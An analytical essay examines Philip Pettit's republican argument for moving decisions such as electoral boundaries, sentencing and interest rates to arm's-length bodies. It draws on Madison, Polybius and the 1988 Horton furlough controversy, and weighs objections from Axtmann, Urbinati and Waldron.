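# The republican case for taking some decisions away from legislators

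## What republicans mean by passion, self-interest and the common good

Republicanism is a tradition of political thought whose followers consider people free when no one, including the state, has unchecked power over them. It is unrelated to the US Republican Party. Its writers include Cicero in Rome, Machiavelli in Florence, John Milton and James Harrington in seventeenth-century England, and several founders of the United States. Historians and philosophers revived it in the late twentieth century. According to *Republicanism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Philip Pettit, a longtime Princeton philosopher, has done more than anyone to develop its idea of freedom.

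In *Depoliticizing Democracy*, Pettit (2004) draws on the republican tradition to argue that elected politicians should give up direct control of some decisions while keeping ultimate control. He calls this depoliticization, and his examples include electoral boundaries, official statistics, interest rates and criminal sentencing. Electoral self-interest, meaning a politician's or party's interest in winning or keeping office, can distort such decisions. So can popular passion, which is strong public feeling, often roused by one vivid event, that keeps people from weighing overall costs and benefits. Governments now face a similar choice about which decisions on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) to take out of the direct control of ministers and legislators.

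### The kindly master

For republicans, freedom means "not being subject to the will of another, even a benevolent other", as Pettit (2024) puts it in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*. A slave whose good-natured master mostly leaves him alone is still unfree, because the master may whip him tomorrow if he feels like it, and only the master's temper prevents this. Many philosophers have instead understood freedom as the absence of interference. On that view the slave is fairly free, and he grows freer over the years as he learns his master's moods and keeps on his good side. Republicans find this absurd, because they think the master's power makes the slave unfree whether or not the master uses it.

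Some critics say that republicans are only asking, in a roundabout way, for security against interference. Republicans reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the two aims call for different remedies. Someone who wanted only to be left alone might try to make the master kinder, while a republican would try to reduce the master's powers or the slave's dependence on him. Republican views about politicians reflect the same preference for limiting powers over improving characters.

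A state can protect people from private masters, but it does so by taxing, forbidding and imprisoning. Pettit (2019), in *The General Will, the Common Good, and a Democracy of Standards*, asks how a state can interfere with its citizens so constantly without becoming a master itself. Good intentions are not enough. Pettit cites Richard Price, an eighteenth-century mathematician and radical, who held that a community under a kindly ruler is no freer than a person under a kindly owner. Good results are not enough either, since a benevolent despot could also deliver them.

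Pettit answers that a democratic people must be able to hold the state to the common good, meaning the interests that citizens share and can openly cite to one another as reasons for a public decision. When people argue about policy, Pettit writes, they come to treat some considerations as relevant and expect everyone else to do the same. General prosperity is one. A single group's complaint, such as that a measure will make life harder for the poor or for people in the countryside, can also qualify if the rest accept it as reasonable. The argument that a measure puts one's own side ahead of another does not qualify, and neither does an appeal to an ideal that others do not share.

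People who agree on which reasons count often weigh them differently. Their shared reasons may then favour settling the question by a procedure, such as a majority vote among representatives, referral to an impartial committee, or even a lottery. Republicans want the state to follow only the common good, because a legislator who settles a question by his own interest subjects the people affected to his will, even if the outcome is decent.

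### Polybius and Madison

People worried that passion or private interest would capture government long before Pettit proposed his remedy. Polybius, a Greek who came to Rome as a hostage in the second century BCE and later wrote its history, thought the Romans had found a protection without planning it. Pettit (2024) summarises Polybius's account of this mixed constitution in *Dispersing Power within the State*. The consuls held military command, as a king would. The senate, made up of current and former magistrates, gave the wealthy a strong voice, while popular assemblies of citizens elected the magistrates. No part could do much alone. Only a magistrate could propose a law, for example, and only the assemblies could pass it. If one part became "puffed up", Polybius wrote, the others would check it. He contrasted this arrangement with tyranny and with a state where a mob manages everything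 "on its own unfettered impulse".

James Madison took up the problem nearly two thousand years later in the Federalist Papers, newspaper essays that urged Americans to ratify their new Constitution. He called the problem faction. Madison (1787) defined a faction in *The Federalist 10* as a group of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, "united and actuated by some common impulse of passion, or of interest" that runs against the rights of others or the lasting interests of the community.

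Madison then applied to legislatures the legal maxim *nemo iudex in sua causa*. "No man is allowed to be a judge in his own cause", he wrote, because his interest would bias his judgment and perhaps corrupt him. A body of men is even less fit to be both judge and party, but legislators are in that position much of the time. A law on private debts sets creditors against debtors, and both have advocates in the legislature that decides the matter. A majority that apportions taxes saves itself every shilling it shifts onto the minority. Madison saw no way to avoid this within lawmaking, where "the parties are and must be themselves the judges". He did not count on better politicians either, since "enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm". Pettit extends the maxim to politicians' interest in re-election, while the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule has attacked it as a guide to designing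 constitutions.

Madison thought the causes of faction lay in human nature, so a government could remove them only by abolishing liberty or by giving everyone the same opinions and interests. He therefore sought to control the effects of faction through elected representation in a large country, not through unelected bodies. Representatives might filter public opinion, and the country's size would make it harder for a single passion or interest to unite a majority. He contrasted this scheme with "pure Democracy", in which citizens assemble and govern in person. Pettit (2025), in *The what, the why and the how of democracy*, notes that the word "democracy" took on its purely electoral sense only in the mid-nineteenth century, so the founders could reject "democracy" and embrace elections.

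Even a large country might act on passion. In *The Federalist 63*, an essay that Alexander Hamilton also claimed, Madison (1788) defended a senate chosen by the state legislatures for six-year terms. He granted that the "cool and deliberate sense of the community" ought to prevail in the end. But he argued that the people, "stimulated by some irregular passion, or some illicit advantage", or misled by self-interested men, sometimes demand measures that they will later regret. A senate could then delay those measures "until reason, justice and truth, can regain their authority over the public mind". Madison's example was Athens, whose citizens could vote the same men "the hemlock on one day, and statues on the next". In this passage, the senate's job is to delay the decision until the public is calmer, and the public still has the final say.

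Madison does not hand policy to officials outside the electoral chain in either essay, and Polybius relied on the parts of the constitution to restrain one another. Pettit shares their diagnosis but draws on a wider set of institutions. He counts the electoral commission, the central bank and the bureau of statistics, along with the courts, among the separate centres of power in a modern state.

### Whose passion?

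Roland Axtmann, a political scientist at Swansea University, takes a less favourable view of this history. In *Freedom and Political Form* (2019), he argues that fear of the common people, and above all of a poor majority, is present throughout it. Cicero blamed the failures of Athens on ignorant men in the assembly. Milton did not count "the rabble" among the people fit to rule, and Harrington, who wanted a natural aristocracy to manage debate, wrote that "debate in the people maketh anarchy".

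After American independence, state legislatures elected on a wider franchise passed debt and tax relief. According to Axtmann, this alarmed the men who met in Philadelphia in 1787 to write the Constitution, several of whom complained of too much democracy. Gouverneur Morris, a Pennsylvania delegate who was franker than most, said the size of the country would favour "the schemes of the Rich", because ordinary people could not act together over such distances.

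Madison's words support much of this. In *The Federalist 10* he called the unequal distribution of property "the most common and durable" source of factions, and the "improper or wicked" projects he listed at the end were paper money, the abolition of debts and the equal division of property. Debtors and the poor had most to gain from all of them. But his maxim applies to creditors as much as to debtors. In *The Federalist 63*, Madison warned that representatives may betray the people, though the people can never wilfully betray their own interests.

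Present-day republicans concede the elitism and call it a prejudice of the period. They argue that nothing in their idea of freedom restricts it to propertied men, and that its consequences are radical once it covers everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out this defence, which works better for freedom than for passion. Anyone who wants to shield a decision from public feeling still has to say how to tell a passion from a grievance. Pettit would presumably ask whether people can back the feeling with reasons that others accept as relevant. Axtmann objects that Pettit never explains what a "neutral" consideration would be in any actual area of policy. That objection has force when the concern is passion, but much less when it is electoral self-interest, because we can see that a legislator has a stake in his own seat without a theory of what the poor really want.

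### Handing over the keys

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Pettit's example of power without mastery. Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him not to return them without twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads.

Bob's public counterpart is an arm's-length body, which decides without day-to-day direction from elected politicians but within a mandate, the goal and limits that a legislature sets for it. Andrea's instructions to Bob correspond to this mandate. The twenty-four hours' notice corresponds to the override, the power of elected politicians to set aside the body's decision or change its mandate by an open procedure. Andrea can always get her keys back, but the notice requirement prevents her from getting them immediately at midnight, in the state of mind that worried her in the first place.

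Bob has power over Andrea, yet he is not her master, because he must answer to her. Republicans disagree about what makes such power acceptable. Some hold that it is enough if commonly known rules, procedures or goals reliably control it. Pettit and others require that the people subject to the power control it themselves, directly or indirectly. A clear mandate partly meets the first standard, and a usable override partly meets the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, as a case where officials can hold wide discretion without making anyone less free, provided they answer to publicly understood goals. Unlike Andrea, who hands over her own keys and lives with the result herself, legislators hand over decisions that bind everybody else.

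### Expertise, bias and commitment

Andrea did not pick Bob for his knowledge of drink. People hand over decisions for at least three different reasons, and people arguing about independent agencies often fail to distinguish them.

Expertise is the most familiar reason for delegating a decision. A patient lets a surgeon decide how to operate because the surgeon knows more. But expertise on its own is a weak reason for making a public body independent, because a legislature that lacks only knowledge can ask for advice and has no reason to ignore it.

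Bias is a different problem. A mother should not referee her daughter's football match, even if she knows the rules better than anyone else on the field. Advising her would not solve the problem, because she could ignore the advice. Her replacement must be competent and have no child in the game, but need not know more than she does. Strong feeling can disqualify someone in much the same way as a personal stake, at least until the feeling passes.

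Even a well-informed and well-meaning decision-maker may have a problem with commitment, because others don't believe their promises. A landlord might promise to keep the rent low for years. Once the tenant has moved in and paid for a new kitchen, raising the rent looks better to the landlord than keeping his word, and a tenant who foresees this will not pay for the kitchen. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the best policy to promise today is no longer the best to carry out once others have relied on the promise. Letting someone with nothing to gain from a higher rent set it would make the promise believable.

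Madison came close to this third reason when he argued that an assembly with short terms could supply only "one or two links in a chain of measures", and that long-term policies needed a longer-lasting body. But he was concerned with continuity, and nobody in his example had relied on a promise that the assembly would later want to break.

The republican case for delegation rests mainly on the risk of bias among legislators. Pettit argues that politicians may well have the whole community's interests at heart but will still respond to their own interest in re-election. He wants arm's-length officials to take over certain decisions because elected representatives would face temptations, not because they lack knowledge. He would also draw on expertise by putting experts on a sentencing commission, alongside members who represent the people as a whole. Axtmann quotes him as expecting unelected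 authorities to decide as the people would "if they had all the relevant information or expertise", and takes this as a sign that Pettit would cede political power to professionals.

Specialists know more than legislators about almost every subject, so an argument from expertise could justify taking almost any decision away from legislators. An argument from bias applies to fewer decisions, because whoever makes it has to identify the personal interest or passion that would distort the particular decision.

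## How electoral incentives distort decisions, in Pettit's argument

Pettit identifies the interests and passions that worry him in two papers that share much of their text. He wrote *Deliberative Democracy and the Case for Depoliticising Government* (2001) with Australia in mind, where he was then a professor. In *Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004), he reworked the material for an international readership and added discussion of central banks and an American election. He describes four distortions in all. Sometimes politicians protect their own seats, and at other times they chase votes by giving way to public anger, to moral ideals or to whichever lobby makes itself heard.

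Referendums would bypass politicians altogether, but Pettit rejects them in the 2001 paper, mainly because voters who are each consistent can together approve policies that contradict one another. Suppose three people vote on taxes, defence and other spending as separate questions. The first opposes a tax rise and wants to spend more on defence and less on everything else. The second also opposes a tax rise but wants to spend less on defence and more on everything else. The third would raise taxes and spend more on both. Each person's budget adds up, but by two votes to one they reject the tax rise and approve more spending on both defence and everything else. A party or a committee could notice the problem and think again, but a whole electorate has no way of doing so. Pettit therefore wants the people to choose representatives and only rarely to decide policy, so the incentives those representatives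 face still matter.

### Politicians' own seats

A legislator who helps to draw electoral boundaries is choosing some of her own voters. She may sincerely believe that the line that saves her seat is also the fairest one, so Pettit's complaint does not depend on her being dishonest. Many countries have given the job to an electoral commission, which Pettit treats as the model for his other proposals. The commission works from strict guidelines that all the parties have accepted, and it can expect a public outcry if it cannot justify its decisions. Parliament keeps what Pettit calls hands-off control, and its members avoid many fruitless battles.

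Pettit calls interest rates the outstanding example of a decision that democracies have taken away from legislators for fear of electoral interests, though he gives them only one sentence in 2004 and none in 2001. He is presumably thinking of the temptation to cut rates shortly before an election, since voters enjoy the easier credit first and suffer the inflation later. Economists more often argue from time inconsistency, which would be a problem even for a government that never had to face an election.

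Pettit also worries about marginal seats, districts that a small shift in votes could hand to another party. A government with money for one new hospital has a reason to build it in a marginal seat even if people elsewhere need it more. He thinks choices like this come up every day in national and state politics, and he proposes a new commission to police them.

### Public anger and Willie Horton

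To illustrate popular passion, Pettit imagines a criminal justice system that works quite well and rarely sends people to prison. Most offenders do community service instead. Sooner or later one of them will commit a horrific crime that a prison sentence would have prevented. A politician, especially one in opposition, can then denounce the whole system, and newspapers and television stations will help because outrage attracts an audience. Nobody can point to the crimes that the lenient system prevented. Rival politicians are afraid to look soft on crime, so sentences get longer, prisons cost more, and crime may even rise.

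Pettit (2002), in *Is Criminal Justice Politically Feasible?*, describes an "outrage dynamic" in which somebody exposes an evil, the public is outraged, and the government reacts. Outrage can produce good laws, for instance when people learn how a factory treats its workers. Pettit objects when the government reacts without considering how the new policy will affect all the cases that nobody has heard about.

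Pettit's example in 2001 was New South Wales, where parties had competed at elections to appear tougher on crime. The state was reportedly imprisoning offenders at twice the rate of neighbouring Victoria, with no visible benefit in its crime figures. In 2004 he used an American example, the case of William Horton. Horton was serving life without parole for murder in Massachusetts when he failed to return from a furlough, a short leave from prison, in 1986. The next year he attacked a couple in Maryland and raped the woman. When Michael Dukakis, the governor of Massachusetts, became the Democratic candidate for president in 1988, his opponent, George H. W. Bush, raised the case repeatedly, and the campaign made Horton famous as "Willie". Voters in focus groups that May had reacted strongly to the case, according to *1988 Bush VS. Dukakis*, part of The Living Room Candidate, an online archive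 of campaign advertisements.

Pettit singles out the second televised debate. The Commission on Presidential Debates' *October 13, 1988 Debate Transcript* (1988) records that the first question was whether Dukakis would want the death penalty for a man who raped and murdered Dukakis's wife. Dukakis said no and defended his answer on policy grounds, saying that he saw no evidence that the death penalty deterred anyone and that his state had the lowest murder rate of any industrial state.

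The statistics on furloughs also supported Dukakis. According to the *Statistical Description of the Massachusetts Furlough Program 1972-1987*, the state granted 121,713 furloughs in those years, and 428 of them ended in an escape. Prisoners serving life for first-degree murder were furloughed 2,434 times between 1981 and 1986 and escaped three times. Among prisoners released in 1984, 12% of those who had been on furlough reoffended, compared with 31% of those who had not. That gap proves little by itself, because officials presumably gave furloughs to the safer prisoners. But *Does Incapacitation Guarantee Public Safety?* (Leclair and Guarino-Ghezzi, 1991) allowed for the risk that men released in the 1970s already posed, and found that furloughs still appeared to reduce reoffending. The Los Angeles Times' *Separating Fact From Fiction in Debate Salvos* pointed out that 45 other states also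 had furloughs and that a Republican governor had created the Massachusetts programme.

Horton is still an awkward example for Pettit. His imaginary offender receives a light sentence, whereas Horton was serving life without parole, so sentencing guidelines would not have kept him inside. A commission would also have needed authority over prison leave. Not everyone who objected was acting out of passion. People could reasonably ask why a man who was never supposed to leave prison needed practice at living outside it. The answer was that some prisoners like him did leave. Between 1981 and 1986, Massachusetts released nine first-degree murderers after commuting their sentences, and all nine had been on furlough. Someone could consider this calmly and still think that nine releases did not justify the risk.

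Race complicates the example further, though Pettit does not mention it. Horton was black and the couple were white, and Jesse Jackson, the runner-up for the Democratic nomination, accused the makers of the advertisements of playing on racial fear. To the extent that Jackson was right, the example supports Pettit's argument, because racial fear is the kind of motive that people cannot openly offer one another as a reason.

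Pettit writes that Dukakis "arguably" lost the initiative in the election over Horton. Even that may overstate the effect, since academic forecasters had expected Bush to win before the campaign began, according to *Party Competition and Media Messages*. But Pettit's argument requires only that politicians believed the attack had worked, and there is good evidence that they did. Dukakis's side put out a furlough advertisement that October, as the Los Angeles Times' *Both Campaigns Launch Ads on Prison Furlough Issue* (1988) reported, and his campaign attacked Bush over a federal prisoner who had killed a woman after escaping from a halfway house. Years later Bill Keller, who edited a news site on criminal justice, told The World that the episode had taught Democrats to be "tougher than tough".

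Pettit's remedy is a sentencing commission. Parliament would appoint it to write guidelines, monitor any changes in practice and judge those changes by their total costs and benefits to the community.

### Moral ideals

Pettit thinks politicians can exploit aspirational morality, his term for convictions about how people ought to live, as easily as they exploit anger. Unlike anger, which fades, these convictions may last a lifetime. His main example is prostitution. He supposes that a country has legalised it within strict limits, and that this serves the common good better than a ban would, because sex workers in a criminal underworld have no legal protection from abuse and less chance to guard against disease. A politician then asks voters whether they approve of prostitution, and most do not and vote accordingly.

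In Pettit's prostitution example, the government has to choose between regulation and a ban, which have different consequences, but voters respond by expressing their morals. A person can think prostitution wrong and still prefer regulation to a ban that will not stamp it out, but the campaign leaves no room for that view. Pettit cites Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky, who argued that people often vote to express what they stand for, since one vote almost never changes the result. He thinks drug laws suffer from the same problem, and he calls taking the high moral ground on drugs "good politics but not necessarily good government".

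Pettit proposes another arm's-length forum, with members from different sections of public opinion and from the relevant professions. It would advise on which widely disapproved activities to legalise and how to regulate them, and it would follow the results over the long term.

This is the least persuasive of the four cases, because Pettit stipulates that regulation serves the common good better. Many opponents of legal prostitution believe that buying sex harms the person who sells it, and his own account of the common good allows objections based on harm to a fellow citizen. The forum would have to decide which objections concern harm and which express an ideal that others need not share, but people who disagree about prostitution disagree about exactly that. Delay would not help much either, because a sincere moral conviction may be just as strong a year later, unlike the passions that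 Madison expected a senate to let cool.

### Lobbies

The remaining distortion comes from ordinary self-interest. Suppose a new airport would be worth $20 to each of a million travellers and would cost 2,000 nearby households $5,000 each. The benefit would total $20 million and the cost $10 million. Few travellers will give up an evening to defend $20, while the households have good reason to hire a lawyer and fill the public meeting. A politician who listens for the loudest response will hear mostly from the households. Pettit takes this reasoning from the economist Mancur Olson and applies it to roads, prisons and public utilities as well as airports.

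The 2,000 families may have a fair complaint and might well deserve compensation. Pettit objects only to deciding the matter by how well organised they are.

Here Pettit recommends the deliberative opinion poll, which James Fishkin devised at the University of Texas, rather than a commission. Organisers draw a random sample of perhaps three hundred people, give them time to gather information and discuss the issue, and then poll them. The government learns what the public would think if people had looked into the question properly. Several countries, including Australia, had tried such polls by 2001.

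A poll, however, leaves the decision with politicians. If they have been giving way to a lobby because it can hurt them at the next election, they can ignore the three hundred participants and give way again. A published result might embarrass them, or help a minister who already wanted to resist the lobby, but it is a weak remedy for bias because it is still only advice. Pettit counts the poll as depoliticization, but it changes what politicians know and what they can get away with, while his other proposals change who decides or who must approve.

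### The argument in five steps

Pettit does not number his premises, but the case for handing over a decision runs roughly as follows.

1. Public decisions should rest on reasons that citizens share.
2. In some areas, elected politicians have motives that displace those reasons.
3. Such motives would displace those reasons less if an arm's-length body decided.
4. Elected politicians would keep ultimate control over that body.
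5. Elected politicians should therefore hand the decision over.

The first premise comes from the republican idea of freedom. In 2001 Pettit called the result a "republic of reasons", where the state must justify what it does and citizens can challenge the justification. Some theorists distrust the whole approach. *Unpolitical Democracy* (2010), for example, objects that friends of democracy now use deliberation as an antidote to democratic procedures themselves.

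Pettit argues that citizens have no assurance that politicians will decide for the right reasons when their own seats are at stake. A republican would object to this even if the politicians happened to behave well, just as he would object to a kindly master. Pettit therefore doesn't have to show that politicians usually decide badly to support his second premise.

The third premise is the hardest to defend because it is a comparison. Even if elections distort legislators' decisions, it does not follow that a commission's decisions would be free of distortion. Its members may want to be reappointed, to find a good job afterwards, or to keep the respect of their profession. A lobby may also find it easier to win over nine commissioners than a parliament. Whether these pressures distort decisions less than elections do depends on the body and the decision, so only evidence can settle it. This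 would require comparing decisions before and after a transfer of power, or comparing places that made the transfer with similar places that did not.

Pettit offers little evidence of this kind. He does explain why electoral commissions should behave better, which is that they must justify themselves under rules that every party has accepted. But for sentencing he writes that a commission is the "only hope", and for lobbies that a deliberative poll would "surely" help. His comparison of New South Wales with Victoria concerns the second premise, since it suggests what a bidding war between parties can do. It does not support the third, because he never attributes Victoria's lower imprisonment rate to a commission. If anything, Victoria suggests that a state can imprison far fewer people without one. These are short papers, though, and in 2004 he hopes only that readers will agree that depoliticization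 "often makes sense". He spends the rest of that paper arguing that it is compatible with democracy.

The fourth premise is meant to reassure democrats, but it also lets the original temptation return. A politician who can win votes by denouncing a lenient sentence can also win them by denouncing the commission behind it and promising to overrule it. Much therefore depends on how the override works and whether using it openly would hurt a politician.

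### Three questions for any case

Anyone who wants to apply the argument to a particular decision can ask three questions.

1. What is the temptation?
2. Is there an agreed standard for a good decision?
3. Does the transfer improve decisions?

An answer to the first question should identify who gains and how. The second question matters because somebody has to write the body's mandate. Without an agreed standard, its members would rely on their own values, and nobody could tell whether they had done the job badly. Answering the third requires a record of what happened when a government handed over this decision or a very similar one.

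Pettit's proposed commission for marginal seats does well on one question and poorly on the others. It would operate at arm's length from parliament and government. Ministers might need its approval for any spending above a set amount that benefited a district where the last result was close enough to count as marginal.

An extra thousand votes could win a marginal seat but would make no difference in a safe one, so a party in government gains more by spending in the marginal seat. Pettit's evidence that governments act on this incentive is thin, though. He cites a newspaper report from May 2001 in which Gary Humphries, Canberra's chief minister, thought the city had done very well in the federal budget for a place with no marginal seats. Nobody commented on the remark, and Pettit concludes that people take such favouritism for granted. They may, but Humphries was also saying that a city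 without marginal seats had done well. A comparison of spending in marginal and safe seats with similar needs would help.

A bigger problem is that the commission would have no standard for judging much of this spending. Pettit's two thresholds, the amount of money and the closeness of the result, determine which spending it would examine but not what it should approve. If a government wants to make road junctions safer, the commission can compare the government's list of junctions with the accident figures. But it could not use such figures to decide whether a town should get a research laboratory or a naval contract, or whether the money should have gone on a tax cut instead. The parties fight elections over these choices, and a commission that ruled on them would be making a large part of the budget.

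There is no record to show whether decisions would improve, and Pettit asks only that people investigate whether the idea is feasible. One foreseeable difficulty is that ministers could split a large grant into several small ones, or write the rules of a national programme so that marginal seats qualified. Another is that the commission could block a bad project in a marginal seat but could not help a safe seat that the government had neglected.

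A narrower version would avoid some of this. Ministers would decide how much to spend on safer junctions, and an arm's-length body would choose which junctions to improve. Researchers could then check its choices against the accident figures and compare those choices with the ones ministers used to make.

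## Why taking a decision away from politicians might still be democratic

An arm's-length body might choose road junctions better than ministers do, but voters could still complain that they never elected it. Better results would not resolve that complaint, because a wise king might also choose the right junctions. Pettit responds by asking what popular control of government is for.

### Will and reasons

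In *Depoliticizing Democracy*, Pettit contrasts two conceptions of democracy. In the more familiar one, democracy lets a people impose its collective will, much as an independent adult runs her own life. Referendums do this most directly, while elections do it less directly by letting voters choose representatives for their programmes and remove them later. Pettit concedes that anyone who holds this view must regard depoliticization as undemocratic. If parliament lets a commission set sentencing guidelines, the voters' will counts for less, however good the guidelines are.

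On Pettit's preferred conception of democracy, the people control government so that it is guided by reasons they all accept. He thinks only popular control can be expected to achieve this, but it need not always take the form of a vote. Legislators who draw their own electoral boundaries may disregard these shared reasons. A commission that follows rules accepted by every party may then serve them better than the people's own representatives would.

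In his 2019 paper, Pettit treats the common good as a constraint that rules out some policies and leaves others open. The economist Joseph Schumpeter mocked the idea of a common good that implies "definite answers to all questions", and Pettit agrees that no such thing exists. People need a procedure for choosing among the remaining policies, and their shared reasons must support that procedure too.

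He proposes what he calls the tough-luck test. Someone will always have a prison or an airport built near her home. If the government chose the site because it favours other people over her, she has reason to resent the decision, as does a town that loses its hospital because the government favours a marginal seat. If the decision came from a process that guards against favouritism, she may be just as sorry about the noise, but she can put it down to bad luck.

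### Three voters and a bridge

In 2019, Pettit argues mainly against Jean-Jacques Rousseau, the eighteenth-century philosopher who thought that people stay free under laws that express the "general will", meaning the part of each citizen's will that is concerned with the common interest. Pettit explains the idea with a case like Andrea's. When her friend refuses to return the keys at midnight, he is holding her to her own lasting will, so she has no complaint. Unlike Andrea, who knows what she wanted, a citizen who votes against a law and loses does not recognise the law as her will at all, and Rousseau has to tell her that she was mistaken about her own will. Pettit finds this wholly implausible, even if the other voters are well informed and impartial.

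Majorities can also contradict themselves, as the three voters did over taxes and spending, and Pettit uses this to argue against Rousseau. He states the problem using the letters p and q, but it is easier to follow with a concrete example. Suppose Ann, Ben and Mary vote on three questions about a bridge.

| | Does the town need a bridge? | Can it afford one? | Does it need one and can it afford one? |
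|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | No | Yes | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Mary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

By majority they hold that the town needs a bridge and that it can afford one, but they deny that both are true.

They could avoid this by treating each vote as provisional, checking its result against the earlier ones and changing one of the results if they clash. But the votes don't settle which result to change, and changing any of the three overrules two of the three people. Whichever they change, nobody can plausibly tell all three that the outcome was their will all along.

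Pettit (2024) adds in *Dispersing Power within the State* that different electoral rules or district boundaries would lead to a different conclusion about what the people want. Majorities may even prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Politicians who claim to carry out "the will of the people" therefore often claim more than any vote could establish.

The example weakens the complaint that arm's-length bodies thwart the people's will, but it leaves open who should decide about the bridge. It does not show that majorities usually contradict themselves, and the contradiction here would disappear if Ben decided that the town could afford the bridge. Unelected bodies can face the same problem, since three commissioners could vote exactly as Ann, Ben and Mary did. Pettit developed the problem from work by Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager on how courts with several judges reach decisions. An elected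 parliament can also revise its votes, just as a commission can.

### Missed policies and unjustified ones

If shared reasons ought to guide government, a government can go wrong in two ways. It can miss a policy those reasons support, which Pettit calls a false negative, or adopt one they do not support, which he calls a false positive.

Elections help governments find policies they would otherwise miss. If commuters across a city want a late bus and it would cost little, some party has a reason to notice the demand, promise the bus, and keep that promise once in office. Pettit admits that campaign money and lobbying routinely distort this competition between parties.

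Elections are worse at stopping unjustified policies. A majority can vote itself an advantage that no shared reason supports, and insiders can arrange favours that voters never hear about. Pettit therefore wants people to be able to challenge decisions through courts, tribunals and ombudsmen, who investigate complaints against public authorities. He compares citizens to newspaper editors and politicians to writers. An editor sometimes rejects or rewrites an article, but more often the writer leaves out whatever she knows the editor would cut. Even when the editor changes nothing, he shares responsibility for the article because he could have stopped it.

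Pettit compares constitutional limits, compulsory consultation and arm's-length bodies to the guidelines that newspaper editors give writers in advance. Editors who had to fight over every article would never get a newspaper out. The political safeguards similarly prevent abuses that people would otherwise have to challenge one at a time. Without an independent statistician, for example, somebody would have to contest every suspicious unemployment figure.

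The comparison with editors suits a court or an auditor better than a central bank. Editors mostly judge what others have written, but a central bank sets the interest rate itself, and an electoral commission draws the district map. These bodies are authors too, and they can make both kinds of mistake. A sentencing commission might approve an indefensible sentence for burglary, or never think of a better one. It would need critics of its own, but no rival party would be looking for the ideas it had missed.

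### Three objections to dispersed power

In 2024 Pettit defended the wider idea of a state with many centres of power, including courts and arm's-length bodies. The oldest objection is that such a state has no sovereign. The French jurist Jean Bodin raised it in 1576, four years after the St Bartholomew's Day massacre of French Protestants had stirred fears of civil war. He argued that laws are commands, that commands need a commander, and that several commanders might contradict one another. Thomas Hobbes later compared a divided state to a man with another man growing out of his side.

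Pettit accepts that a state needs a single final authority, but thinks the state as a whole can be that authority. He borrows an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in which a visitor sees all the Oxford colleges and then asks to see the university. The visitor has already seen it, because the colleges make up the university when they work together under common rules. In the same way, voters, parliament, courts and the central bank can together make up a sovereign state.

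This is a good answer to Bodin, but much depends on the common rules. If parliament and the central bank both claimed the last word on interest rates, a clear mandate and an override would help resolve the dispute, but telling them that they belonged to the same state would not.

The familiar democratic objection is that nobody elected the people who would make these decisions. Pettit replies that the Greeks called a system democratic if ordinary people had considerable power in it, however they came to have it. Their model was Athens, which held hardly any elections. Citizens today can take an authority to court, protest against it, or rely on another authority to restrain it. The law can require officials to explain their decisions and appointments to follow an open procedure. Much of this control works even when nobody is using it, because officials know that somebody could. Pettit would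 also let citizens start referendums on the constitutional framework, with protection against lobbies, but he rejects referendums on ordinary policy.

Pettit (2024) argues in *Democracy*, his notes for a talk in Australia, that electing the chief statistician would introduce motives that might conflict with the job. A statistician who needed votes would have the same reason as a minister to announce good news.

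Pettit requires citizens to have equal access to these other forms of control, which is a demanding condition. Lawsuits cost money, and journalists ignore most complaints. If a citizen is poor and her complaint doesn't interest journalists, her vote may be the only control she has that is equal to everyone else's.

The remaining objection is that dispersing power makes government inefficient, as in the United States. Pettit agrees that American government suffers from gridlock, but he blames an extreme form of dispersal. Americans elect the president separately from Congress, and members of Congress can vote as they like without bringing down the government. A lobby may need to persuade only a few of them, sometimes only one, to block a bill. In Australia, members of parliament choose the prime minister and must keep supporting the government or risk its fall, so a lobby has to win over a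 minister or a whole party. Australia also has an independent electoral commission, central bank, statistics bureau, audit office and anti-corruption commission.

Pettit calls parts of this explanation tentative and says it needs empirical checking. Two countries are a small sample, and Australia also differs in making voting compulsory. But he needs to show only that a country can have all these arm's-length bodies and still pass laws, which would make American gridlock a poor argument against them.

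### The value of taking sides

Nadia Urbinati, a political theorist at Columbia University, thinks that arguments like Pettit's misunderstand political judgment. Her article *Unpolitical Democracy* cites Pettit's 2004 paper and criticises supporters of democracy who are unhappy that its partisanship erodes impartial judgment. She objects that they judge politics by a model designed for justice.

*Parties are not an Option in Representative Democracy* (Urbinati 2009) makes a positive case for partisanship. A representative makes laws for everybody, but only some people voted for her, and they did so because they share her outlook. Shared ideas, rather than a legally enforceable contract, connect her to these voters, and a party maintains that connection between elections. Legislators generally vote in public so that voters can compare a representative's judgment with their own. A representative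 would have little claim to represent anyone without this kind of sympathy for one side, although it would disqualify a judge from hearing a case.

Urbinati also argues that citizens create a society's political divisions by forming alliances and arguing, so the divisions aren't simply there for a neutral body to discover. For example, workers who each worry privately about money may become a political force only after a party persuades them that they share a grievance, and an impartial commission would have no reason to organise them.

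According to Bíba (2024), in *Democracy and Opinion*, Urbinati thinks citizens have two powers, which should stay distinct. They exercise "will" through authoritative decisions and "opinion" through public argument, which influences those decisions without formal authority. She calls unpolitical democracy a disfigurement because it uses opinion to search for objective truth.

Pettit can answer much of this. He relies on partisan competition to find policies that government would otherwise miss, and in 2024 he praised Australian parties for offering voters programmes that their candidates must support. He also rejects rule by people who claim to know the objective common good. A neutral electoral commission arguably protects partisanship, since parties can compete hard only if they trust the count.

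His answer works less well for sentencing. A commission that judges sentences by their total costs and benefits has already taken a position on what punishment is for. Someone who thinks a violent man deserves ten years, even if the costs exceed the benefits, would disagree with the commission's purpose, so its members' impartiality would not satisfy her. Urbinati's criticism is strongest in cases like this, where a body must choose between rival political outlooks before it can start work.

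### Equal votes

Even people who sincerely want the common good may never agree on what it requires. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron bases his case against courts that strike down legislation on this disagreement. In a passage that Eisgruber (2002) quotes in *Democracy and Disagreement*, Waldron argues that giving each vote equal weight "is a way of respecting persons". A majority vote can respect the people who lose it because their opinions counted as much as anyone else's.

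Judges also disagree about rights, and when nine of them cannot agree, they vote. Moving a question from parliament to a court therefore replaces one majority vote with another among far fewer people, and ordinary citizens have no equal say in it. Waldron's argument applies equally to a commission whose members disagree about what the common good requires.

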